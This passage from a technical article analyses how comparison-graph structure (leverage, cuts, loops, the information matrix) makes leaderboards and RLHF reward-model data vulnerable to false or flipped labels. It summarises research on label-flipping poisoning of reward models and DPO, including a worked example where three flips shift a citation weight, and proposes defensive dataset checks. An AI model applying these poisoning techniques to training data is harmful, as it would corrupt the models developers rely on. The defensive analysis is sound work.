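$$\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma_a}{n_a}}-\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma_a}{n_a+1}}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of votes on the pair and $\Sigma_a$ is the estimated variance of its win rate. Between pairs with equal variance, one with a quarter as many votes comes up about eight times as often. The rule would strengthen thinly compared pairs, but it ignores indirect routes, so it also spends votes on pairs that already have a low resistance. Its use of earlier results is compatible with Yang and Ma's guarantee for honest votes.

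Arena says that its reweighting keeps scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities are. Reweighting can correct for how often a model met particular opponents, but it can't supply missing comparisons. It also gives more weight to any false votes between rarely paired models, so if the fit counts each vote for such a pair five times, it counts the false ones five times too.

Keeping a few long-lived models in regular rotation would link old and new generations of models, which voter screening can't do. In the earlier example with two generations, having five connecting models instead of one, each with 1,000 votes against either generation, would reduce the effect of the ten flipped votes from 7 points to 1.4. Singh and colleagues propose retiring the bottom 30% of each licence group, which would treat developers more evenly but wouldn't necessarily keep the models that connect generations.

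## Reward-model data: many small graphs joined by a shared model

A leaderboard ranks a fixed list of models, but a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. Developers collect comparisons in which a judge reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. They fit the reward model to these comparisons so that it can score any response to any prompt, then train the chatbot to write responses that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design as a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the model's last internal state into a single number. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, as leaderboard operators do.

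### One pair per prompt

In the comparison graph, each node is a response together with its prompt, and each edge is a comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that judges typically compare each response only once, so $N$ responses have $N/2$ comparisons. The graph is then a set of isolated edges. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset has 160,800 pairs. If no response appears twice, connecting the graph would take at least 160,799 more comparisons.

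Fitting a separate score to every response would not work here. Each comparison would have a leverage of 1, and its single label would put the winner's score infinitely far above the loser's. A false label would reverse only its own pair and would not contradict any other comparison, but the fit could not score a new response.

The missing links between prompts matter less than one might expect, because the chatbot only chooses between responses to the prompt it has been given. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) note in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* that adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the best policy for the chatbot. The graph's more serious limitation is that it provides no way to apply the verdict on one pair to other pairs.

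### Shared features instead of shared items

Suppose that $d$ numerical features describe each response, and that its reward is the sum of those features weighted by $\theta$. For comparison $c$, let $z_c$ be the first response's features minus the second's. The first response's lead in reward, usually called the margin, is then $\theta^\top z_c$. A pair of responses about gardening and a pair about tax law both provide evidence about the same weights.

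Let $y_c=1$ if the first response won and 0 if it lost, and let $p_c$ be the fitted chance that it wins. At the maximum likelihood fit,

$$\sum_c (y_c-p_c)\,z_c=0$$

Flipping $y_c$ from 0 to 1 adds $z_c$ to the left-hand side. By the same linear approximation as for Bradley–Terry scores, the weights then change by $\Delta\theta$, where

$$H\,\Delta\theta\approx z_c,\qquad H=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_iz_i^\top$$

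The margin of any other pair $t$ therefore changes by about

$$z_t^\top H^{-1}z_c$$

The Fisher information matrix $H$ takes the place of the Laplacian. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses this matrix to choose comparisons, taking the features from the layer just before a neural reward model's final linear layer. If each response instead has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others, then $z_c=e_i-e_j$ and $H$ is the weighted Laplacian $L_p$. Replacing the inverse with the pseudoinverse then gives the formula for Bradley–Terry scores on a graph.

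The push from a flip is exactly $z_c$, whatever the current weights are. Only the resulting movement of the weights is approximate. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a similar result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. If the features are fixed and the policy is log-linear, one flip shifts the gradient of the training objective by a fixed multiple of that pair's feature difference.

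A comparison's leverage is now $p_c(1-p_c)\,z_c^\top H^{-1}z_c$, and the leverages sum to $d$ if the feature differences span all $d$ dimensions. With the 4,096 features of Llama-2-7B and the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF, the average leverage is 0.025 instead of 1. Most of the error in a typical false label therefore ends up in the residual, where it conflicts with other labels.

These conflicts take the place of inconsistent loops. If a weighted sum of several pairs' feature differences is zero, the same weighted sum of their margins must also be zero. These figures give at least 156,704 independent relations of this kind. Because the relations depend on the features, honest labels will also conflict when two pairs have similar features but people have good reasons to judge them differently.

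Kusaka and colleagues show that, for fixed features, a set of changes $\zeta_c$ to the pairs' win rates affects the fitted reward only through $\sum\zeta_c z_c$. Changes for which this sum is zero are the counterpart of circulations and have no effect on the reward.

### Ten pairs that decide one feature

Take a reward with two features: a response's length in hundreds of words, and whether it cites a source. The dataset has 1,000 pairs. In 990 of them, one response is a hundred words longer and neither cites a source. In the other ten, the lengths are equal and only one response cites a source. Judges are evenly split on both questions, so every $p_c$ is ½ and

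$$H=\begin{pmatrix}247.5&0\\0&2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Flipping one of the 990 length labels moves the weight on length by 0.004, while flipping one of the ten citation labels moves the weight on citations by 0.4, about a hundred times as much. Each length label has a leverage of 0.001, and each citation label has a leverage of 0.1.

The ten pairs act like the edge that joined two clusters in the small model graphs. If we group responses by whether they cite a source, all but ten comparisons stay inside a group, and the weight on citations is the distance between the groups. Flipping three of the ten labels changes the record from 5–5 to 8–2 in favour of citations. The fitted weight rises from 0 to 1.39, so the reward model predicts that people prefer the response with a source 80% of the time, on every prompt where the two responses are otherwise equal. The three flips are 0.3% of the labels,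 while moving the weight on length by the same amount takes 297 flips.

One flip can have this effect even when the rare feature appears alongside other features. If the ten responses with citations are also a hundred words longer than the responses they are compared with, one flip still moves the weight on citations by 0.4, because the other 990 pairs determine the effect of length.

Yang, Xu and Lai prove limits on what a small number of flips can do. Suppose an attacker's flips must add up to a push of length $G$, no flip contributes more than $B$, and the cosine of the angle between any two contributions is at most $\mu$ in absolute value. Then $K$ flips can't succeed if

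$$G^2>B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big)$$

With $G=10$ and $B=1$, the attacker needs at least 10 flips if all contributions can point the same way, 28 if $\mu=0.1$ and 100 if they are all at right angles to each other. Diverse pairs therefore protect against attacks that need a large total push. They do little to protect the weight on citations, because only ten pairs inform that weight and so the attack above needs a push of just 3.

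A penalty on large weights gives only limited protection. Adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the objective adds $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of $H$. With $\lambda=2.5$, a citation flip moves the weight by about 0.2 instead of 0.4, while a length flip has almost the same effect as before. But the penalty also reduces the effect of correct comparisons, so a genuine 8–2 preference for citations now gives a weight of 0.61 instead of 1.39. Reversing that preference still takes four flips, since three make the record 5–5 and the weight zero.

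If no pair differs in citations, $H$ has no inverse and the labels don't determine that weight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model is underdetermined outside the coverage of its data. The model's score there depends on the penalty, the starting values and the training procedure.

### Several responses ranked by one person

Judges can also rank more than two responses at once. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback and published in 2022, judges ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine.

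Each prompt then has a complete graph instead of an isolated edge, but this graph is less robust than it looks, because pairs taken from one ranking are always consistent, even if the ranking is false. Suppose A is the best of four responses, followed by B, C and D, and a malicious judge moves D to the top. Three of the six pairs are now false. These three are the only comparisons across the cut that separates D from the rest, yet no triangle contains a contradiction.

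If six different people judged the six pairs and the honest ones always picked the better response, a malicious judge assigned to A and D could reverse only that result. Two of the four triangles would then contain a cycle. Moving D to the top without a cycle would take three malicious judges, one for each of D's comparisons. If 5% of judges are malicious and assignments are random, all three of a given response's comparisons go to malicious judges on about one prompt in 8,000. With rankings, a malicious judge controls the whole order on one prompt in 20, although both designs give malicious judges about 5% of the pairs.

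Consistency is evidence against random labelling only when the verdicts are separate. If a coin flip decided each pair, the six pairs among four responses would form a consistent order 38% of the time, but the 36 pairs among nine responses would do so only about once in 190,000 attempts. Separate verdicts on nine responses that all agree with one order would therefore be strong evidence against random labelling. The 36 pairs from a single ranking provide no such evidence, because they agree by construction. Separate verdicts take more reading, since six judges with one pair each read twelve responses in total, while one person could rank the same four responses by reading only those four.

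A single ranking also hides the cycles that can arise when judges honestly disagree, but it can still conflict with labels on other prompts through the shared features.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), preference datasets now usually store a prompt with one preferred and one rejected response, though some contain longer rankings or ratings. Kusaka and colleagues use two public datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, in this form. A dataset of pairs may have started as rankings or ratings, so anyone checking it for contradictions needs to know who judged which pairs.

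### Experiments with false labels

Kusaka and colleagues tested whether an attacker can flip fewer labels by choosing which pairs to falsify. They started from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a chatbot's answers longer. They looked for a smaller set of flips that should produce the same reward, and trained three language models with DPO on the resulting data. The table lists the results by number of pairs per feature.

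| Dataset | Model | Pairs per feature | Reduction in flips | Increase in answer length, original attack | Increase, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13B | 14 | 8% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7B | 18 | 11% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13B | 31 | 20% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7B | 39 | 30% | 108% | 87% |
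| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30% | 55% | 27% |

The saving grows steadily with the number of pairs per feature. This fits the theory, because when pairs far outnumber features, many different sets of flips push the weights the same way, and the attacker can choose the smallest set. On a third dataset, with 3,820 pairs, the models had more features than training pairs, and the method saved nothing. So although extra pairs reduce the average effect of a single flip, they also give the attacker more flips to choose from.

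On HH-RLHF, the attack needed fewer flips but also became weaker. For Phi-3.5-mini, the number of flips fell by 30% but the added length fell by half. Llama-2-7B was the only model for which the effect shrank by a smaller proportion than the number of flips, and the standard error of its original result was 36 percentage points. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the attack kept more of its effect, but the number of flips fell only slightly. Even in the best case, the attacker had to flip about 3.5% of the labels.

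Sun and colleagues varied which responses were compared, in experiments with random errors and no adversary. An existing reward model acted as the judge, and the chance of a correct label was $\sigma(\beta\,|\Delta r|)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\Delta r$ is the difference in quality and $\beta$ is the judge's skill. Pairs close in quality therefore had more errors. The researchers trained reward models on 40,000 labels for Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless prompts, with responses from six versions of Gemma and Llama 3. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 500 new responses and scored its choice with the judge.

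Pairs of similar responses gave the worst results. When each pair consisted of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, reward models often failed to improve the chatbot's answers. Pairing responses to different prompts helped greatly in this case, but made little difference when each pair consisted of the best and worst of ten. Randomly chosen responses to the same prompt were about as close in quality as the middle-ranked ones, so ordinary datasets may resemble the middle-ranked pairs.

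A better-connected response graph can't explain the improvement, because 40,000 comparisons among 80,000 responses leave the graph in at least 40,000 pieces, however the responses are paired. Part of the gain must come from more accurate labels. In Sun and colleagues' normal-distribution example, 67.5% of same-prompt labels are correct when $\beta$ times the standard deviation of quality within a prompt is 1. If average quality also varies between prompts by the same amount, 72.5% of cross-prompt labels are correct. The cross-prompt pairs may also have covered more directions in the feature space, but the experiments don't separate the two effects.

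In a separate test, Sun and colleagues kept the number of labels at 40,000 and varied the judge's skill, which produced error rates from 5% to 38%. The Bradley–Terry models did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. As the error rate rose, their performance fell more than that of classifiers that ignored the pairing and learned only which responses had won and which had lost. Random errors are a mild test because they fall on common and rare features alike, whereas an attacker could put all the errors on the ten citation pairs.

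### Where the analogy with a graph stops

Neural features usually change during training, which makes $H$ a local estimate. Kusaka and colleagues note that with trainable features, several different reward functions may fit the same labels equally well, so whether an attack succeeds can depend on the starting point and the training algorithm. Yang, Xu and Lai find that for general DPO policies, the push from a flipped label also depends on the current parameters. A calculation that uses the features from the start of training may therefore misjudge a label's effect at the end.

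In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe a way to join responses without a fixed list of features. Their graph has an edge for every comparison, plus edges between responses whose rewards are already correlated in the pretrained model, for instance because they mean similar things. A comparison can then affect the estimated reward of a response several edges away. They measure the uncertainty between two responses along the single best path, whereas effective resistance combines all paths. Their measure would therefore not count the benefit of a second, equally good path, which matters if an adversary has corrupted the first.

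They also compared independently written responses with responses that branch from shared openings, using about 20,000 pairs per task. Chatbots trained on the branching data won 65% of comparisons on average over three tasks. GPT-4 supplied the labels and nobody falsified any, so the experiment measured efficiency and did not test resistance to attack.

The cut-majority condition has no established counterpart for neural reward models. For fixed features and exactly measured margins, the argument for the absolute-error fit still works. That fit recovers the true weights if, for every direction $\psi\ne0$,

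$$\sum_{\text{honest}}|z_c^\top\psi|>\sum_{\text{corrupted}}|z_c^\top\psi|$$

In the citation example, this requires more than half of the ten citation pairs to be uncorrupted. But reward-model data usually have a single win or loss for each pair instead of an exact margin, and a network that learns its own features has no fixed set of directions to check.

Methods with guarantees need a different kind of data. *CURATRON* can filter corrupted comparisons when many responses to the same prompt have been compared with one another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its theorem for complete data allows one corrupted comparison per response only if the prompt has more than 1,024 responses, while the usual dataset has two per prompt.

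## Which response pairs to label

A developer who collects new preference data can choose the comparison graph before anyone votes. With a fixed budget, more comparisons per prompt mean fewer prompts, so the developer has to decide how many prompts to give up for more cross-checking.

### Ten labels on five responses

Suppose a developer collects ten labels on five responses to one prompt. Judges could compare every pair once, compare each neighbouring pair in a ring twice, or compare one central response with each of the others two or three times.

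| | Every pair once | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average leverage | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Largest leverage | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Labels in the smallest cut | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Pairs in that cut | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Independent loops | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Average resistance between two responses | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Algebraic connectivity | 5 | 2.8 | 2 |

(The number of independent loops is the number of pairs that could go before the graph became a tree.)

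Low leverage limits the effect of one false label, and the three plans have the same average leverage. A plan whose smallest cut contains many labels is better protected against several false labels that agree with one another. In the complete graph or the ring, flipping two labels can leave the evidence about a response evenly split, while in the star one flip is enough for some responses. The ring has ten cuts of four labels, some of which separate two responses from the other three. The complete graph has only five such cuts, and each isolates a single response.

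Loops protect against faults that affect a whole pair. Each plan has six labels more than the minimum of four that connects five responses, so each provides six independent checks. In the star, all six compare labels on the same pair. They can expose a rater who disagrees with the others, but not an interface that swapped the two answers for everyone. In the complete graph, all six checks compare different pairs, so they could expose the swap. The ring has five checks of the first kind and one of the second. (If one person ranks all five responses, the loops check nothing.)

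With a fixed number of labels, labeling more pairs per prompt means covering fewer prompts. A developer with 40,000 labels could label all ten pairs among five responses on each of 4,000 prompts (the dense plan) or one pair on each of 40,000 prompts (the thin plan). If one prompt in 1,000 is about drug doses, the dense plan includes about four such prompts and the thin plan about 40. The dense plan also gives a reward model less information about its features. The ten feature differences among five responses span at most four dimensions, because six of them can be calculated by adding and subtracting the other four, whereas ten pairs from ten prompts can span ten.

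A triangle is the smallest design with a loop made of different pairs. It takes three labels per prompt, so the same budget covers about 13,300 prompts, but each label has a leverage of 2/3 in the prompt's own graph. Another option is to label one pair on most prompts and every pair on a small random sample of prompts. That would provide an estimate of how often raters contradict one another while keeping most of the coverage.

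### Responses that share an opening

Developers usually sample each response independently. Qiu and colleagues instead have a language model write a complete answer, then cut it into segments and have the model write new endings from points along the way. This produces a tree of text in which every path from the prompt to a leaf is a full response. They pair the leaves at random, so the comparison graph need not be a tree. With eight leaves, 16 of the 28 possible pairs contain responses that diverge at the first fork.

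Their theory measures how uncertain one response's reward remains when another's is known, averaged over pairs of responses. The tree has an advantage when the pretrained model's links between similar responses are uncertain and the task is so varied that splitting the responses into $M$ clusters reduces the uncertainty within each cluster like $M^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Its bound for $N$ comparisons is then smaller by a factor of

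$$\frac{(\log N)^{1-\alpha}}{\log\log N}$$

If the uncertainty in the links instead shrinks to zero, independent sampling has a bound smaller by a factor of $(\log N)^{2\alpha/(2+\alpha)}$. For less varied tasks, the two designs have bounds of the same order. With 20,000 comparisons and $\alpha=1/2$, the tree's advantage is a factor of 1.4 and its disadvantage a factor of 2.5, ignoring constants that could easily outweigh either. The theory therefore doesn't show which design would do better at this size.

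The experiments give clearer support. GPT-4 compared the answers of chatbots trained with each kind of data, and of the models they started from:

| Task | Tree beats independent | Tree beats starting model | Independent beats starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (HH-RLHF) | 74% | 78% | 72% |
| Primary-school maths (GSM-8K) | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| Dialogue summaries (DialogSum) | 58% | 66% | 58% |

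In another test, each reward model picked the best of 4 to 512 responses, and the researchers fine-tuned a chatbot on its choices. As the number of responses increased, the chatbot kept improving with the tree-trained model's choices but hardly changed with the other model's.

The labelling task also differed between the designs. When responses shared an opening, GPT-4 was given the opening as context and focused on the rest, which may have made its labels more accurate. Some of the gain could therefore come from better labels instead of the structure of the data. The study is about generalization rather than poisoning.

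### Comparing answers to different prompts

A developer can also increase variety by pairing responses to different prompts. In the experiments described in the previous section, Sun and colleagues found that these cross-prompt pairs tended to help more when responses to the same prompt were closer in quality, and the correlation was strong.

They also prove that cross-prompt labels are on average at least as accurate as same-prompt ones. The proof assumes that the quality of responses to each prompt has a symmetric distribution with one peak, and that the chance of a correct label rises with the quality gap between the two responses, but at a decreasing rate. Differences in average quality between prompts then widen the typical gap, which makes the better response easier to pick.

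Part of that extra accuracy may be of little use. If response quality varies as much between prompts as within them, half of the variance in the quality gap between responses to different prompts comes from the prompts. A judge may correctly prefer a polite greeting to a muddled answer about tax law, but a chatbot has to respond to whichever prompt it receives.

The theorem also assumes that a judge's accuracy depends only on the size of the gap, which seems doubtful for people. Someone can compare two explanations of the same tax rule, but comparing an explanation with a poem requires a common standard. Asking which reply is more harmful may provide one, but asking which is more helpful often won't. In the experiments, the labels came from existing reward models, which can score any response to any prompt. If such a model was trained only on same-prompt pairs, its data contained no direct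 evidence about how responses to different prompts compare, so some of its cross-prompt labels may be arbitrary. Before paying for thousands of cross-prompt labels, a developer could have several people label the same few hundred pairs and measure how often they agree.

### Choosing the most informative pairs

Active learning uses the current reward model to decide which pairs to label next. Shen and colleagues start each round with 500 random prompts and ten responses to each, which gives 22,500 same-prompt pairs. For each candidate pair $c$, the current reward model supplies the feature difference $z_c$ from its last layer and the predicted chance $\hat p_c$ that the first response wins. The aim is to find the set $C$ of a given size that maximizes

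$$\det\Big(\sum_{c\in C}\hat p_c(1-\hat p_c)\,z_cz_c^\top\Big)$$

Statisticians call a set of pairs D-optimal if it maximizes the determinant of the information matrix from the previous section. The larger the determinant, the smaller the volume of plausible reward weights. This criterion favours pairs whose feature differences point in many directions and whose outcomes are hard to predict.

There are far too many possible sets to try each one, so Shen and colleagues give every candidate a weight of 1, calculate how quickly the determinant changes with each weight, and send the candidates with the largest derivatives to the judges. They then retrain the whole reward model on all the labels collected so far and begin another round. A second version of the method adds the information from earlier labels to the matrix, so that it doesn't keep choosing pairs that repeat that information.

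They compared eight selection rules using three language models and two datasets, with existing reward models as judges. The two D-optimal rules were best at ranking new responses and at picking one response out of 500, and their results varied least between runs. They worked better with batches of 125 labels than with batches of 1,000. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cautions that such methods rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers haven't fully studied how good those approximations are.

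If $M$ is the information matrix for all the candidates, the derivative for pair $c$ is

$$\det(M)\;\hat p_c(1-\hat p_c)\,z_c^\top M^{-1}z_c$$

The determinant is the same for every candidate pair, and the rest of the expression is the pair's leverage in the pool, so the rule picks the pairs with the highest leverage. If judges labelled the whole pool, a false label on one of these pairs would do the most damage.

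In 990 of the previous section's 1,000 pairs, the responses differ only in length, and in the other ten they differ only in whether one cites a source. With a budget of 20 labels, the rule picks all ten citation pairs and ten length pairs. This is sensible because a random sample of 20 would miss all ten citation pairs about 82% of the time. But each length label now has a leverage of 0.1, compared with 0.001 when judges labelled all 1,000 pairs. Average leverage is the number of features divided by the number of labels, so using fewer labels makes each one more influential on average.

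The problem is worse if only one candidate pair differs in citations. Its leverage in the pool is 1, so the rule is certain to pick it, and its label alone decides the weight on citations. Anyone who can submit responses could exploit this by writing one with an unusual feature, which would make its pairs more likely to be chosen for labeling. None of these experiments included an attacker, so the possibility of this attack is an inference from the selection rule.

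Labelling some pairs more than once would solve much of this. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which implies that if $N$ labels can be divided among the candidate pairs in any proportions, a D-optimal design with $d$ features has a largest leverage of $d/N$. This is also the average leverage, so no design can have a lower maximum. In the example with one citation pair, the optimal design assigns ten of the 20 labels to that pair, and each of those ten has a leverage of 0.1. The weakness therefore comes from labelling every pair only once.

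A developer could also cap the leverage directly. If a pair has $m$ labels, none of them can have a leverage above $1/m$, so ten labels on a pair always satisfy a cap of 0.1. Fewer are enough when other pairs provide evidence about the same features. Discarding pairs that exceed the cap would require fewer labels, but it could leave the reward model with no evidence about a rare feature. Even three raters per pair help considerably. If 5% of raters are malicious, a single label comes from a malicious rater 5% of the time, but malicious raters form a majority of three randomly chosen raters only 0.7% of the time. New pairs with the same feature are better where they exist, because repeated labels on one pair can't show whether people like citations in general or preferred that response for some other reason.

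Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design is the wrong target when the goal is to predict which response wins. It reduces uncertainty even for pairs whose winner is already clear. They propose a design that minimizes the largest value of

$$\frac{\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}}{|z^\top\theta|}$$

over all pairs, where $H$ is the information matrix of the labelled pairs and $\theta$ contains the true reward weights. The ratio is the standard error of the margin divided by the margin, so near ties receive more labels. In practice $\theta$ is unknown, and their algorithm approximates this allocation as labels come in.

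Zhao and Jun's criterion doesn't quite suit false labels. Suppose one pair has a margin of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, and another has a margin of 1 with a standard error of 0.5. Both margins are two standard errors from zero, so the criterion gives the pairs equal priority. But by the flips-needed rule, reversing the first takes about 20 flips and reversing the second takes about four. Removing the square root from the criterion would give the second pair priority, though Zhao and Jun's guarantees assume honest labels and don't cover that version.

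### Repairing a table of comparisons

A developer could also collect many comparisons on each prompt and repair them afterwards instead of preventing corruption. *CURATRON* puts the log-odds for every pair of responses to one prompt into a table. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each entry is the difference between two scores, so the table has rank 2 (every row is a combination of the same two rows). False results add a second table that is mostly zeros. The method uses robust principal component analysis to separate this sparse table from the low-rank one, then ranks the responses by their number of wins in the repaired table. If some pairs are missing, it fills in the gaps first.

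The theorem for complete data requires fewer than $n/(1024\mu^2)$ corrupted comparisons at each response, where $\mu$ is at least 1 and grows when a few responses have extreme scores. The minimum of 1,024 responses in the previous section assumes $\mu=1$. For evenly spaced scores, $\mu^2$ is about 2, which roughly doubles the minimum. The formula for $\mu$ printed in the paper grows like $\sqrt n$, which would rule out even one corrupted comparison no matter how many responses there are.

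With missing pairs, the theorem also requires each false change to be at most about $(\log n)/n$ times the smallest gap between two scores, and requires on the order of $n^4$ comparisons per pair. For 15 responses, ignoring constants, the limit is 18% of the smallest gap, and each pair needs about 50,000 comparisons. A change that small couldn't reverse the order of even the two most closely matched responses.

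The method did much better in tests with 15 responses to one prompt. It recovered the table exactly with 10% of the pairs corrupted and none missing, or with about 40% missing and none corrupted. With 10% corrupted and another 10% missing, the error was around 1%. The researchers then added 15 artificial bad responses and assumed that every real response would beat them 73% of the time. This raised the corruption the method could tolerate to 40% when no pairs were missing.

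These tests placed the corruption at random. An adversary could instead change seven of one response's 14 results so that they all fit the same false score. The response's true score could then not be recovered, by the cut-majority theorem, even though under 7% of the 105 pairs had been changed. The artificial responses wouldn't help, because every real response has the same assumed record against them.

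A larger test used 80 prompts with up to 34 responses each, and win rates derived from GPT-4's ratings. The simulated adversary inserted five dismissive answers per prompt and gave them false wins. A chatbot trained on the original data scored 8.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Training on the corrupted data instead lowered the score to 0% and made the answers 90% shorter, while training on the repaired data gave 10.8%. The repair removed the dismissive answers' influence, but it shouldn't have raised the score above that of the original data. The 2.6-point difference is nearly four standard errors, so either training runs vary more than those errors allow for, or the repair changed something else.

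This approach would be expensive with real labels. Comparing every pair of 15 responses to a prompt, with 100 labels per pair to estimate the log-odds, takes 10,500 labels, so a budget of 40,000 labels would cover three prompts.

### Checks for a finished dataset

A dataset builder can calculate all of the following from a list of who compared which responses, without knowing which labels are false.

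| Check | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Connected components | With more than one, the comparisons don't determine how the groups' scores line up | Theorem |
| Pairs in the smallest cut | Altering half of these pairs can make the true scores unrecoverable | Theorem, for exact win rates |
| Labels in the smallest cut | About half this many flips leave the evidence evenly split | Inference |
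| Largest leverage | How far one false label can move its own pair's score difference | Theorem for least squares, approximation for Bradley–Terry, inference for neural reward models |
| Independent loops | How many checks exist between different pairs | Exact count; the evidence that loops expose false labels comes mainly from simulations |
| Raters per pair | How many people would have to collude | Theorem with many votes per pair, inference with two or three |
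| Algebraic connectivity | How large the random error in the scores can be | Theorem of Yang and Ma, for honest labels only |

The number of independent loops is the number of compared pairs, minus the number of responses, plus the number of components. Standard algorithms find the smallest cut without examining every possible way to divide the graph. If the graph has several components, the builder should run the cut and connectivity checks on each one.

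The rater check should cover cuts as well as pairs, because the number of raters per pair is the same whether one person labelled a whole cut or a different person labelled each pair in it. For each small cut, the builder should find the smallest number of people who together supplied at least half of its labels.

With one pair per prompt, the response graph gives the same results for every dataset, so the information matrix is more useful for checking the data. Its rank shows whether the data determine every weight, and it also gives each label's leverage. Setting every predicted chance of a win to one half makes this calculation safer, because false labels can otherwise make the model overconfident about a pair and lower that pair's apparent leverage. Using features from the pretrained model is also safer, because training on the suspect labels may change the features.

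For reward models, the nearest equivalent of a small cut is a feature on which few pairs differ. A builder can list the features that matter, such as citations, refusals or a particular language, and count how many pairs differ on each one and how many raters labelled them. The citation example has ten such pairs, so one person who labelled five of them could cancel out everyone else's verdicts on citations.
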